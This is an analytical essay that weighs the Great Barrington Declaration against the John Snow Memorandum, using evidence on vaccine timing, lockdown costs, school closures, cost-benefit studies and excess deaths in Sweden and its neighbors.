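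Someone writing in early October could therefore reasonably fear waiting a year or more for a vaccine. The Declaration's warning about keeping restrictions until a vaccine arrived made most sense on that assumption. But the Declaration gave no expected date, although the first results might be only weeks away, and the case for letting infection spread in the meantime depended heavily on when a vaccine would arrive.

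### From the first results to the vaccination of older people

Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90 percent effective, and Moderna reported a similar result a week later. *Assessing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake and Effectiveness* reports that British regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, vaccination began on 8 December, and regulators approved the Oxford vaccine, made by AstraZeneca, on 30 December. Britain thus began vaccinating people outside trials less than eight weeks after the Memorandum. American regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine in the second week of December and Moderna's a week later.

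Britain vaccinated care home residents, older people and clinically vulnerable people first, and delayed second doses to give more people a first one. *Vaccine Confidence and Hesitancy at the Start of COVID-19 Vaccine Deployment* describes this delay as a gamble that later evidence justified, because a single dose protected well against severe disease. By mid-February 2021, about nine in ten people aged 70 and over in England had received a first dose. More than half of Americans aged 65 and over had completed vaccination by early April.

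Vaccines came too late for nearly all of the people who died of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom and the United States in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The United Kingdom had reported about 42,000 deaths by 29 September 2020, according to *Parents' and guardians' views on the acceptability of a future COVID-19 vaccine*. By mid-February 2021 the total was about 117,000, so roughly 75,000 people had died in four and a half months. In the United States, about 350,000 people died between the start of October and the start of April.

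These deaths show how much a country could lose by waiting for a vaccine without holding infections down, but not that focused protection would have saved more people. At the 222 deaths per 100,000 that Smith and colleagues calculated for leaky shielding, an epidemic in a country of 67 million would kill about 149,000 people, twice as many as died in Britain during the wait. The comparison is rough because some Britons were already immune and the model leaves out deaths from overcrowded hospitals. But a three-month epidemic would have infected most people before the vaccine could help them.

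Alwan and colleagues had also predicted new treatments within months, but that prediction was less accurate. Doctors already had dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. The United States did not authorize Paxlovid, an antiviral pill that greatly reduced the risk of severe illness in unvaccinated high-risk patients, until December 2021. For most of the first year, ending suppression therefore depended on vaccines.

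### How many deaths vaccines prevented

Researchers can't count the deaths that vaccines prevented, so they have to estimate them by modeling a world without vaccines. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, Watson and colleagues fitted a transmission model to officially reported COVID-19 deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccination. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. When they fitted the model to excess deaths instead, the estimate rose to 19.8 million. Most of those deaths were prevented by protecting the vaccinated people themselves.

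The model's main weakness is its assumption that, without vaccines, people and governments would not have become more cautious as deaths rose, though in reality many did. If they had reduced contacts, fewer people would have died than the model estimates, but restrictions would have lasted longer. The excess-death estimate is also uncertain for countries with poor death records.

In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Ioannidis and colleagues put the number of deaths prevented by vaccination worldwide much lower, at 2.5 million by late 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They multiplied the number of people in each age group by estimates of the share infected, the fatality rate and the protection from vaccination. They assumed lower fatality rates and less effective vaccines than Watson and colleagues did, and they did not count deaths prevented by slower spread. They estimated that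 about nine in ten of the people saved were aged 60 and over.

These estimates differ enough to affect a judgment about waiting, because the benefit of a delay is the number of deaths a remedy can still prevent. But even by the lower estimate, the benefit is large and concentrated in the group both letters proposed protecting.

### A calculation of the value of waiting

Suppose a government can reopen now or hold infections down while it waits for a remedy. Waiting pays when:

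p × B > c × T

Here B is the number of deaths the remedy would prevent, p is the chance that it arrives in time, and T is the number of months the government waits. The harm of restrictions has to be in the same unit as B, so c is the number of deaths that would be as bad as one month of restrictions. The right value of c is a separate dispute about how much harm restrictions do.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A country of 10 million people would have 20,000 COVID-19 deaths if it reopened now with imperfect shielding, a rate close to Smith and colleagues' result. It would have 2,000 if it reopened after a remedy that prevents 90 percent of those deaths became available, so B is 18,000. Each month of restrictions does as much harm as 1,500 deaths. For simplicity, suppression is assumed to prevent all COVID-19 deaths while it lasts.

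| When the remedy arrives | Deaths prevented by the remedy | Cost of waiting | Net result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | 18,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 better |
| After 24 months | 18,000 | 36,000 | 18,000 worse |
| Never, and the government gives up after 24 months | 0 | 36,000 | 36,000 worse |

The break-even point is 12 months. The first two rows assume the same virus and remedy, but the better policy changes because the remedy takes longer to arrive. The better policy also depends on how many deaths each month of waiting causes. At 500 a month, even a 24-month wait would result in 6,000 fewer deaths overall. At 5,000 a month, a wait of only four months would result in 2,000 more.

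A government has to decide before it knows whether or when a remedy will arrive. Suppose it gives a 70 percent chance to a remedy after 4 months, 20 percent to one after 24 months, and 10 percent to none at all. Waiting up to 24 months is then, on average, 1,200 better than reopening now. Giving up after six months without a remedy raises that average to 5,700, because it avoids the largest losses. With the six-month limit, waiting is better on average than reopening now if the chance of a remedy after four months is above 43 percent.

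The forecasts of autumn 2020 fell on both sides of that figure. Two people who agreed about the disease and the harm of restrictions could have reached opposite conclusions, one favoring waiting because they trusted the superforecasters' 70 percent and the other favoring reopening because they trusted the Metaculus users' 27 percent. However, the two forecasting questions were not identical, and a remedy that missed the four-month date might still have come soon enough. In the example, one that arrives after eight months leaves the country 6,000 better off.

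A government that waits can reopen later if the news is bad, but it cannot undo infections if it lets most people catch the virus before a vaccine appears. That favors a short wait when important results are due within weeks. But the benefit of waiting shrinks if suppression fails. If half of the 20,000 deaths happen during a four-month wait, the remedy can prevent only 9,000 of the remaining 10,000, and the net benefit falls from 12,000 to 3,000. Britain and the United States were closer to this case than to the simple version.

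The 24-month case was also realistic for much of the world. McDonnell and colleagues projected that manufacturers would need until September 2023 to make enough doses for everyone. Production went much faster, but rich countries bought most of the early supply. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A government there could have accepted the Memorandum's reasoning and still found the wait for vaccines too harmful.

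### Reopening after suppression

New Zealand and Australia kept infections very low for most of 2020 and 2021. By the end of 2021, New Zealand had recorded about 50 COVID-19 deaths and Australia a little over 2,200. The Delta variant ended elimination in both countries during 2021, but by then vaccination was well under way. Australian states relaxed their rules in late 2021 as they reached targets for vaccinating adults. New Zealand began reopening its border in February 2022, when more than 90 percent of people aged 12 and over had received two doses. The Omicron variant then infected a large share of both populations. About 2,300 New Zealanders and 10,000 Australians died of COVID-19 in 2022, far more than in the two previous years combined, but many more of those infected would have died without vaccination.

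Hong Kong had also kept deaths low, with just over 200 before 2022, and had offered vaccines since early 2021. But when Omicron began spreading there in January 2022, most people aged 80 and over had not received a dose. About 9,000 people died by the end of spring, and hospitals ran out of space. A US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention report found that 96 percent of those who died by late March were 60 or older, and 70 percent of that group were unvaccinated.

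Mainland China dropped most of its controls in December 2022, after protests and with infections already rising. About two thirds of people aged 80 and over had completed a first vaccine course, and 40 percent had received a booster. Boosters were especially important because China relied on inactivated vaccines, which protected older people less well after two doses than Pfizer's did. In Hong Kong, which used both kinds, McMenamin and colleagues estimated that two doses of the Chinese vaccine CoronaVac prevented about 70 percent of severe disease and death in people aged 60 and over, compared with 89 percent for Pfizer's. After three doses, the estimate was about 98 percent for both.

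China's official count of about 60,000 deaths in the first five weeks included only deaths in hospitals. In a 2023 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Xiao and colleagues estimated 1.87 million excess deaths over two months. Their range is wide, from 0.7 to 4.4 million, because they extrapolated to the whole country from obituaries at three Chinese universities and internet searches for funeral terms.

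| Place | Protection of the oldest people at reopening or breakthrough | Period counted | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Nearly all had two doses | All of 2022 | About 45 |
| Australia | Nearly all had two doses | All of 2022 | About 40 |
| Hong Kong | Most had no dose | January to May 2022 | About 120 |
| Mainland China | Two thirds had a first course, 40% a booster | December 2022 to January 2023 | About 130 (range 50 to 310) |

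Differences in vaccination among older people are a strong explanation for much of the gap, although the figures use different measures of death and cover different periods. Hong Kong's crowded housing and China's sudden winter reopening probably also added to the deaths. Hong Kong had about ten months between its first vaccinations and its large wave, but it did not use that time to vaccinate enough older people.

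Successful suppression may have made vaccination harder. An 85-year-old in Hong Kong in 2021 had almost no chance of catching the virus, while rumors about side effects were common, so postponing the vaccine could seem sensible. But the risk stayed low only while suppression held. Alwan and colleagues had criticized countries that wasted the time gained by lockdowns, but their Memorandum set no target for protecting older people before reopening. A workable exit from suppression required both a vaccine and a plan to vaccinate the people most likely to die.

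### Were the Memorandum's authors lucky?

One objection is that Alwan and colleagues were betting on a vaccine that might not have arrived. No large vaccine trial had reported when they wrote. Bingham (2021), in her *Romanes Lecture*, recalled that a new vaccine normally took ten to fifteen years and that more than 95 percent of candidates failed. When the British taskforce began its work, she said, experts put the chance that any COVID-19 vaccine would work at 15 percent. The experts surveyed by Kane and colleagues gave a 40 percent chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit.

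But by October, the general record of vaccines was no longer the best evidence. UnHerd listed reasons for optimism that had existed since spring. Most patients cleared the virus, so the immune system could defeat it. The virus mutated slowly, animal vaccines against other coronaviruses already existed, and companies were running trial phases in parallel with unprecedented funding. Early trials then went well. The superforecasters had raised their forecast from 5 percent in May to 70 percent in September, before either letter appeared.

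The number of candidates also made it more likely that at least one vaccine would work. If each of four trials had a 40 percent chance of failure and the results were independent, the chance of all four failing would be less than 3 percent. The true risk was higher because most of the leading vaccines trained the immune system against the same viral protein, so their results were not fully independent. Governments had also spread their risk by ordering from several companies. Britain, with a population of 66.5 million, ordered 367 million doses from seven companies, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*.

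Advocates of suppression were luckier about how well the vaccines worked. Forecasters expected 50 percent effectiveness, and the first vaccine reached 95 percent. In the illustrative country, a remedy that prevented only half of the deaths would save 10,000 people. Waiting four months for it would still save 4,000 lives on balance, but the break-even point would fall from 12 months to less than 7. Suppression could therefore still be worthwhile with a mediocre vaccine, but only if it came quickly.

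Alwan and colleagues had good reason to expect a vaccine in the first half of 2021, but they were wrong to write as though it were certain to arrive, so their lack of a fallback plan was a weakness.

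## The costs of restrictions and the costs of the epidemic

The calculation of the value of waiting used an invented figure for the harm done by a month of restrictions. The two groups would have chosen very different figures, because they compared restrictions with different alternatives. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya compared the missed screenings and closed schools of 2020 with a return to normal life, so they counted everything that had gone wrong since March as harm from lockdown. Alwan and colleagues compared restrictions with an uncontrolled epidemic that would damage the workforce and overwhelm hospitals. They wrote that "protecting our economies is inextricably tied to controlling COVID-19", and by that comparison restrictions seemed to do almost no additional harm.

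The cost of a restriction is the difference between what happened under it and what would have happened in the same place, with the same virus, without it. People who fear a disease avoid it without being told to, so some losses would have occurred anyway. Suppose a restaurant loses 60 of its 100 daily customers during a stay-at-home order. If 50 of them would have stayed away anyway, the order caused the loss of only 10. The same reasoning applies to the benefits. If most people would have reduced their contacts anyway, the order prevented fewer infections than a comparison with ordinary life suggests.

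### Legal orders and voluntary caution

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Goolsbee and Syverson used location data from about 45 million phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses from March to mid-May 2020. They compared similar businesses that were in the same commuting zone (an area where people live and work) but under different rules. For example, Illinois ordered residents to stay at home on 20 March, while neighboring Wisconsin waited until the following week. In the Quad Cities, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, but Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never were. People on both sides of such a border faced roughly the same outbreak, so a difference in their behavior probably came from the rules.

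Total visits to businesses fell by about 60 percent by mid-April, and legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall. A simpler analysis that ignored the borders between jurisdictions gave an effect about ten times as large, because governments tended to issue orders when people were already frightened. Visits fell more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and more at busy shops than at quiet ones in the same industry. Business activity fell by about 8 percent when governments imposed orders and rose by about 5 percent when they lifted them.

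The border method can underestimate the effect of orders if the orders also change behavior in neighboring counties. *Staggered Health Policy Adoption* reports that mobility in neighboring counties fell a third to a half as much as in the counties that issued orders, mostly where the two shared local media. If the same was true of business visits, the full effect of an order was between 10 and 14 percentage points rather than 7, which is still less than a quarter of the total fall.

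Bank records from Scandinavia support a similar conclusion. The University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020) compares consumer spending in Denmark, which closed many businesses that spring, and Sweden, which did not. Spending fell by about 25 percent in Sweden and 29 percent in Denmark. The comparison assumes that Danes would have cut their spending as much as Swedes did if businesses had stayed open, which is plausible because the two outbreaks began similarly.

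### Why other studies find larger effects

Cronin and Evans (2020), in *Private Precaution and Public Restrictions*, used data from the same phone company but looked at more kinds of behavior and rules. They attributed more than three quarters of the fall in visits to restaurants, hotels, entertainment venues and nonessential shops to private decisions. But rules explained just under half of the fall in visits to essential shops, and nearly three quarters of the increase in people staying at home all day. School closures had a large effect on how many people stayed at home all day, probably because someone had to look after the children.

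In a chapter for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020) compared 128 countries and found that lockdowns and voluntary distancing contributed about equally to the fall in mobility. Voluntary distancing mattered more in rich countries, where more people could work from home or live on savings for a while. Public Health Post's *Change of State* summarizes research by Gregory Wellenius and colleagues, who found that American social distancing orders reduced mobility by 25 percent and shelter-in-place orders reduced it by a further 29 percent. Boston University's *Hey Google, Which Social Distancing Policies Work Best?* reports that mandatory stay-at-home orders in 27 European countries reduced mobility by an average of 16.7 percent.

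Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. A stay-at-home order may have little effect on restaurants that have already lost most of their customers, while closing schools immediately changes parents' daily routines. Researchers also classify government action differently. Cronin and Evans found that declarations of a state of emergency, which imposed few or no restrictions, accounted for 7 to 28 percent of the change in mobility. Researchers who treat these declarations as policy will attribute more of the change to governments than those who treat them as news.

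The statistics are also fragile. Weill, Stigler and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Mobility Policies Impacts*, tested 20 measures of mobility and found that the same policy could appear to increase or decrease movement depending on small choices, such as whether the researcher used a quantity or its logarithm. They still thought the data strongly suggested that orders had a substantial effect. Their criticism applies most to studies that compare counties day by day as rules change, including some that found small effects.

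In rich countries, voluntary caution probably caused much of the early economic loss, and most of it in some kinds of business. Lifting restrictions while infections were common would have recovered only part of that loss. This weakens the Declaration's economic argument, though fear may have faded later in 2020, when people knew more about their own risk. Caselli and colleagues thought early, strict lockdowns might even help the economy in the medium term by reducing infections and therefore fear, as the Memorandum claimed, but they left the question to later research. The comparison is different for schools, because parents could not send their children to a closed school even if they wanted to.

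### Schooling

The Declaration's warning about schools has the most support. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and estimated that students lost about 35 percent of a normal school year's learning. The loss appeared early in the pandemic, and students had not recovered it by the spring of 2022. It was larger in math than in reading, and larger among children from poorer families.

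Comparing schools that reopened with schools that taught remotely helps separate the effect of closures from that of the epidemic. Thomas Kane, Dan Goldhaber and colleagues studied test scores from 2.1 million American students. Students whose schools were open for nearly all of the 2020–21 school year fell about 7 to 10 weeks behind in math. Those whose schools stayed remote for most of the year fell about 13 weeks behind in low-poverty schools and 22 weeks behind in high-poverty ones. Remote teaching roughly doubled the loss in poor schools. Closures also account for some of the loss among students whose schools were open that year, because almost all American schools had closed in the spring of 2020.

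Sweden kept schools open for younger children, and Hallin and colleagues found no loss in reading among Swedish pupils in the first three grades. But Swedish 15-year-olds did worse in 2022 than in 2018 on PISA, an international test run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Express Tribune reported that scores across the OECD's mostly rich member countries fell by 10 points in reading and 15 in math over those years. The OECD saw no clear difference between countries with short and long school closures.

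The latest results make it even harder to blame closures for the whole decline. Average reading and math scores in 2025 were the lowest since the tests began (OECD 2026). *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading fell by another 14 points after 2022 and math by another 9, although schools had long since reopened. The students tested in 2025 were about ten years old when the pandemic began, so early gaps may have held some of them back, but closures cannot explain why reading scores had been falling since about 2012.

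American results are mixed. Harvard Magazine's *How to Overcome Pandemic Learning Losses* (2025) reported that the average student was nearly half a grade behind in math and reading, and that the gap between rich and poor districts had widened. By May 2026, students were still recovering in math and had made their first gains in reading, according to Hough's *US learning rebound underway* (2026). The researchers who produced both sets of results also concluded that American scores were falling before 2020 and that the pandemic accelerated the decline, according to Stanford Graduate School of Education's *US student achievement was falling*.

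The harm from long school closures is a stronger argument against those closures than against suppression. The Memorandum did not call for school closures, and Denmark reopened its primary schools in April 2020 while keeping infections low. But a government that keeps schools open needs other measures strong enough to offset the extra contacts and hold R below 1, and many governments did not achieve this.

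### Delayed care and missed vaccinations

In a 2022 paper in *JAMA Oncology*, Teglia and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and found that screening for breast, colorectal and cervical cancer fell by roughly half between January and October 2020. Maringe and colleagues projected in *The Lancet Oncology* that delayed diagnosis of four common cancers would cause about 3,300 to 3,600 additional deaths in England over five years. That is about 6 deaths per 100,000 people, a serious loss but much smaller than the toll of a large epidemic. The projection leaves out other cancers and other diseases.

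Ziedan, Simon and Wing tried to isolate the effect of state restrictions on medical visits in a 2020 study of records covering more than 35 million Americans. Outpatient visits fell by about 40 percent after early March. State orders to stay at home or close businesses reduced visits by 15 to 16 percent, a little over a third of the total decline. Visits began to recover in mid-April, before most states reopened.

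Some patients in England began avoiding hospitals more than a month before the first lockdown. Mafham and colleagues found that admissions for heart attacks and related emergencies started falling in mid-February 2020 and were 40 percent below normal by the end of March. The government's message to stay at home and protect the health service may have discouraged more people from seeking help, but fear of catching the virus in a hospital probably did too. Hospitals also postponed routine operations to free beds and staff for COVID-19 patients. A larger epidemic would have required more postponements, although critics often count them as a cost of lockdown.

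Childhood vaccination also fell. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the share of the world's infants who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough dropped from 86 percent in 2019 to 81 percent in 2021. It recovered to about 85 percent by 2024, but many children who had missed doses remained unprotected. Restrictions on movement kept some families from clinics, and in March 2020 the WHO advised countries to suspend mass vaccination campaigns because crowds could spread the virus. Fear, supply problems, armed conflict and the diversion of health workers also reduced vaccination. No global estimate convincingly separates these causes. The Declaration correctly identified the harm but had little evidence for attributing all of it to lockdown.

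### Mental health

In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet*, Santomauro and colleagues estimated that the pandemic had added 53 million cases of major depression and 76 million cases of anxiety disorders worldwide in 2020. They had few good surveys from poor countries and filled the gaps with a statistical model. Two years later, Sun and colleagues compared mental health symptoms before and during the pandemic in 134 groups, mostly in richer countries. On average, general mental health and anxiety hardly changed, and depression became slightly worse. Women fared worse, and an average can hide severe harm to a minority, such as teenagers cut off from friends or people confined with an abusive partner.

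Aknin and colleagues (2022) used more than 400,000 survey responses from 15 countries to directly compare the effects of policy and of the epidemic on psychological distress. Stricter rules and more COVID-19 deaths were each associated with slightly more distress, by about the same amount. A rise in deaths could therefore have offset some of the benefit of lifting rules.

### Poor countries

The Declaration's concern about poverty was well founded, especially in poorer countries. The IMF's *Fiscal Policies to Address the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) estimated that the pandemic could push 100 to 110 million people into extreme poverty. The World Bank later put the increase in 2020 at about 70 million. Poor countries would have suffered even without orders of their own, because exports, tourism and money sent home by migrants all fell. But their people were less able to distance voluntarily, so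 orders probably caused a larger share of the local damage there than in Denmark or the United States.

Lockdowns could also prevent fewer COVID-19 deaths where most people were young. Using an economic and epidemic model of 85 countries, Ma, Shapira and colleagues (2021) estimated that for each COVID-19 death a lockdown prevented, as many as 1.76 children in low-income countries could die because their families became poorer, compared with 0.06 in upper-middle-income countries. The result depends on a historical link between recessions and child mortality, which emergency aid could weaken. It still supports shorter and milder lockdowns in the poorest countries, but it does not show that focused protection would have worked there. Multigenerational homes are common in those countries, and hotel rooms or paid leave are harder to fund.

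### The costs missing from the Declaration

The Declaration's list of harms leaves out illness and death among low-risk people. In Smith and colleagues' model, low-risk people accounted for nearly all of the 88 deaths per 100,000 people that still occurred under perfect shielding.

Long COVID, meaning symptoms that last for months after infection, affects many people who were never at high risk of death. The WHO estimated in 2025 that about 6 in 100 people who catch COVID-19 develop it. An earlier international study in *JAMA* found almost the same rate among people with symptomatic infections in 2020 and 2021. The rate was about 3 percent for people under 20. Of those with symptoms at three months, 15 percent still had them after a year. Estimates are much higher in studies that count any lingering symptom, and lower in studies that subtract symptoms people would have had anyway.

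Suppose a country has 8 million people at low risk, 90 percent of them catch the virus, and two thirds of the infected have symptoms. If 6 percent of those with symptoms had long COVID after three months, that would be roughly 290,000 people, of whom about 43,000 would still be ill after a year. Some would have mild symptoms, while others would be unable to work.

Suppression postpones many infections without preventing them, so only part of the harm from long COVID counts against focused protection. But infections postponed until after vaccination were less dangerous. In a 2024 study of American veterans, Xie, Choi and Al-Aly found that about 10 percent of unvaccinated people infected with the early virus had long COVID within a year, compared with 3.5 percent of vaccinated people infected with Omicron. These rates may not apply to a 25-year-old, because veterans are mostly older men. Changes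 in the virus explain some of the fall, but the researchers attributed most of it to vaccines.

Overcrowded hospitals are another harm of the epidemic. Kadri and colleagues studied 558 American hospitals between March and August 2020 and estimated that nearly a quarter of their COVID-19 deaths might have resulted from the strain of caring for so many patients. Patients with other illnesses need the same beds and nurses, so a faster epidemic can also cause some of the delayed care that the Declaration attributed to lockdown.

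### Two cost-benefit studies with opposite verdicts

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from Europe's experience in 2020. Andersson, in *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions?*, found that additional rules had little effect on excess deaths while their economic cost rose quickly. *Coronavirus pandemic in the Nordic countries* describes Sweden's lighter rules as bringing a similar economic recovery but disproportionately many deaths. Neither put a monetary value on the lives lost or saved, as a formal cost-benefit study must.

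Thunström, Newbold and colleagues (2020) estimated that social distancing in the United States would bring a net benefit of about $5.2 trillion. They valued each prevented death at $10 million, a standard figure in American regulation that is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

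Miles, Stedman and Heald concluded that Britain's first lockdown cost more than it was worth. They valued each year of life in good health at £30,000, roughly the most that Britain's health service normally pays for a treatment that adds one. In the scenario most favorable to lockdown, they assumed that it prevented 440,000 deaths and that each person saved gained about ten such years.

| | Thunström and colleagues, United States | Miles and colleagues, Britain, most favorable case |
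|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 1.24 million | 440,000 |
| Deaths prevented per 100,000 people | About 375 | About 660 |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | £300,000 |
| Total benefit | $12.4 trillion | £132 billion |
| Economic cost | $7.2 trillion | £200 billion |
| Value per death at which benefit equals cost | $5.8 million | £455,000 |

The British case assumes more prevented deaths per person than the American study does, so the difference between these columns comes from the value assigned to a life. At 2020 exchange rates, the American value was about 26 times the British one. Applying it to Britain would raise the benefit to more than £3 trillion, while applying the British value to the United States would reduce the benefit to less than $0.5 trillion and reverse the American conclusion as well.

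The number of deaths prevented can matter just as much. The figure of 440,000 came from an early projection of about half a million British deaths if nobody changed their behavior, and Miles and colleagues doubted that so many would have died. If lockdown prevented only 20,000 deaths because people would have been careful without it, preventing each one would have to be worth £10 million, more than even the American value, to justify a cost of £200 billion.

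Age makes it especially difficult to choose a value. At $10 million per death, the death of an 85-year-old counts as much as that of a 30-year-old, whereas counting years of life gives the 30-year-old's death much more weight. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, one of whom also worked on the American study, showed that valuing every remaining year equally reduces the average value of preventing an American COVID-19 death to about $4.5 million. At that value, the benefit in the American study falls to about $5.5 trillion, which is less than the cost. A reader could therefore accept all of the study's epidemiological assumptions and still reject its conclusion.

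The economic cost of the restrictions also depends on how much people would have changed their behavior voluntarily. If half of the £200 billion British loss would have happened without legal orders, lockdown cost £100 billion, and the most favorable case shows a net benefit even at the British value of life. But the same voluntary caution would have slowed the virus, so the estimate of deaths prevented by lockdown should also be lower. Neither study's total includes lost schooling or long COVID, and both assess the restrictions of early 2020, not the Declaration's alternative.

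### Who bore the costs

Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya objected to broad restrictions on moral as well as economic grounds. They thought it unfair to ask young and working-class people to give up education and income for a disease that mainly killed the old. The Great Barrington Declaration describes the underprivileged as "disproportionately harmed" by continued restrictions (UK Covid-19 Inquiry copy).

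Restrictions shifted some of the burden toward younger people. In the study described by the University of Copenhagen, young Danes cut their spending by about 10 percent more than young Swedes, while older Danes cut theirs by about 5 percent less than older Swedes. The researchers suggested that Danish rules had made it safer for older people to go out. Focused protection would have reversed this, giving the young more freedom while older people isolated themselves from a larger epidemic. Caselli and colleagues also found that lockdowns reduced mobility more among women and younger workers, and that the effect on women was especially strong when schools closed.

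But infection was unequal too. Chen and colleagues found that from March to November 2020, deaths among working-age Californians were 22 percent above the expected number overall, 39 percent above it for food and agriculture workers, and 28 percent above it for transport workers. Supporters of the Declaration can point out that these deaths happened under restrictions, which protected people who could work from home while others kept going to work. However, professionals could also have stayed at home voluntarily during an unrestricted epidemic, and cooks and bus drivers would have faced even more infected customers and passengers. Alwan and colleagues warned that uncontrolled spread would deepen existing inequalities and wanted financial and social support alongside the restrictions.

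Government relief could change who bore the losses. The American poverty rate, measured after taxes and government benefits, fell from about 12 percent in 2019 to about 9 percent in 2020, despite the recession, because of large relief payments. Poorer governments could not afford payments on that scale. Even in the United States, the money replaced lost income much more effectively than it made up for lost schooling, and students in high-poverty schools that stayed remote had missed the most.

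## What countries' results and official inquiries show

No country carried out the Great Barrington Declaration in full. None both told low-risk people to live normally while the virus was common and paid for the tests, leave, deliveries and housing that Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya proposed for people at higher risk. So each country's results test only part of the plan. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary caution and set out to protect older people, but it asked people of all ages to keep their distance. Florida lifted most of its restrictions in September 2020 without putting much of the proposed protection in place. New Zealand pursued elimination, which was stricter than the John Snow Memorandum required.

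### How researchers count excess deaths

Countries count COVID-19 deaths differently, and sometimes so do agencies within the same country. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare counts only deaths for which a doctor named COVID-19 as the underlying cause, and it had recorded a little over 15,000 by early 2022. The Public Health Agency, which used a faster method that can include infected people who died of something else, had reported 16,441. Excess deaths avoid this problem because they include deaths from every cause. Researchers calculate them by subtracting an estimate of the deaths expected in a normal year from the actual number.

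Estimates of Sweden's excess deaths in 2020 depend on the choice of baseline, which is a matter of judgment. Sweden had 98,124 deaths that year, 7.9 percent more than the 2015 to 2019 average of about 90,960. But deaths had been unusually low in 2019, and a straight line fitted to the same five years gives only about 90,040 expected deaths for 2020, which raises the excess to 9.0 percent. Compared with 2019 alone, the excess was 10.5 percent. Critics of Sweden sometimes used the 10.5 percent figure, and Sweden's defenders answered that many frail people who would normally have died in 2019 were still alive when the virus arrived.

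Estimates of excess deaths also depend on whether they adjust for age. Suppose a town has 1,000 people over 80 and a tenth of them die each year. If the number of people over 80 grows to 1,050, there will be 105 deaths instead of 100, although nobody's risk has changed. Comparing that total with a simple average of earlier years would count the additional five as excess deaths. An age-adjusted estimate avoids this by comparing death rates within each age group.

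A poor baseline, meaning the number of deaths expected without the pandemic, can reverse a ranking of countries by excess deaths. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet*, Wang and colleagues estimated that Denmark had about 10,400 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, slightly more per person than Sweden. About 111,800 Danes died in those two years, so the estimate implies a baseline of only about 50,700 deaths a year, though more than 52,000 Danes had died in each of the previous five years. Kepp and colleagues, who compared several estimates for the Nordic countries, also found this estimate for Denmark implausible.

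Cumulative excess deaths depend on the end date of the count. If 1,000 people die in 2020 who would otherwise have died in 2022, the excess is 1,000 at the end of 2020 and zero at the end of 2022, even though they lost about 2,000 years of life in total. A low total over several years can mean that few people died early, or that those who did had only a few years left.

### Sweden's restrictions and its care homes

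Sweden used both restrictions and advice to reduce contact between people. In March 2020, it moved upper secondary schools and universities to distance learning, limited restaurants to table service, and banned gatherings of more than 50 people. It banned visits to care homes from 1 April. Health officials asked people to work from home if they could and advised those over 70 to avoid close contact. When infections rose again that autumn, the government lowered the limit on public gatherings to eight people and stopped late-night alcohol sales. In January 2021, a temporary law gave it the power to close businesses.

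Sweden never ordered people to stay at home, and most shops, restaurants and schools for younger children stayed open throughout. It still had a lockdown in the broad sense that the Declaration's website used.

Sweden's attempt to protect older people was the part of its policy closest to focused protection, and it failed in the first wave. Almost nine in ten of the Swedes who died of COVID-19 in 2020 were 70 or older. Of these, about half lived in care homes and more than a quarter received help in their own homes. A government-appointed commission on the pandemic response, led by former judge Mats Melin, found in its first report in December 2020 that Sweden had failed to protect its elderly, according to The Local's *What’s the Coronavirus Commission?* The commissioners named the general spread of the virus in society as the most important cause of illness and death in care homes, followed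 by long-standing structural problems, including low staffing and a lack of medical skills.

Swedish care homes were overwhelmed even though most adults outside them were cutting their contacts. Had those adults returned to normal life, as the Great Barrington Declaration proposed, staff would have brought in the virus more often. The Declaration's supporters can reply that Sweden protected care homes badly and that a better-prepared country would have done more.

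### One country, two records

By the end of 2020, Sweden had recorded about 90 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people. Denmark had about 22, Finland 10 and Norway 8. The gap in deaths from all causes was also large that year, but it did not last. The following table compares average yearly deaths with the average for 2017 to 2019, using totals from each country's statistics office.

| Country | 2020 | 2020 to 2022 | 2020 to 2023 |
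|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +7.9% | +4.4% | +4.2% |
| Denmark | +0.9% | +5.4% | +6.0% |
| Norway | −0.4% | +5.0% | +5.6% |
| Finland | +2.6% | +8.7% | +9.9% |

Sweden has by far the worst result in the first column and the best in the other two. Critics of its policy can compare it with its neighbors in 2020, while supporters can extend the period to 2023 or compare it with Italy, Spain and Britain, and all of these comparisons use real deaths.

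The later columns are less reliable because the baseline doesn't account for aging or population growth. Estimates that adjust for these can put Denmark and Norway slightly ahead of Sweden again over the whole period, though by much less than in 2020. Some of the improvement in Sweden's position also comes from the deaths in 2020 of frail people who would probably have died later in the period. The rest comes mainly from its neighbors' higher death rates in 2022, when they had lifted their restrictions and Omicron infected much of the population.

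The year 2020 deserves more weight in judging the dispute between the two letters. It was the only period when nobody had a vaccine, and the Declaration was a plan for doing without one. Deaths in Norway in 2022 provide little evidence about whether holding infections down in 2020 was wise, because most Norwegians had been vaccinated by 2022 and many who caught the virus survived because of it.

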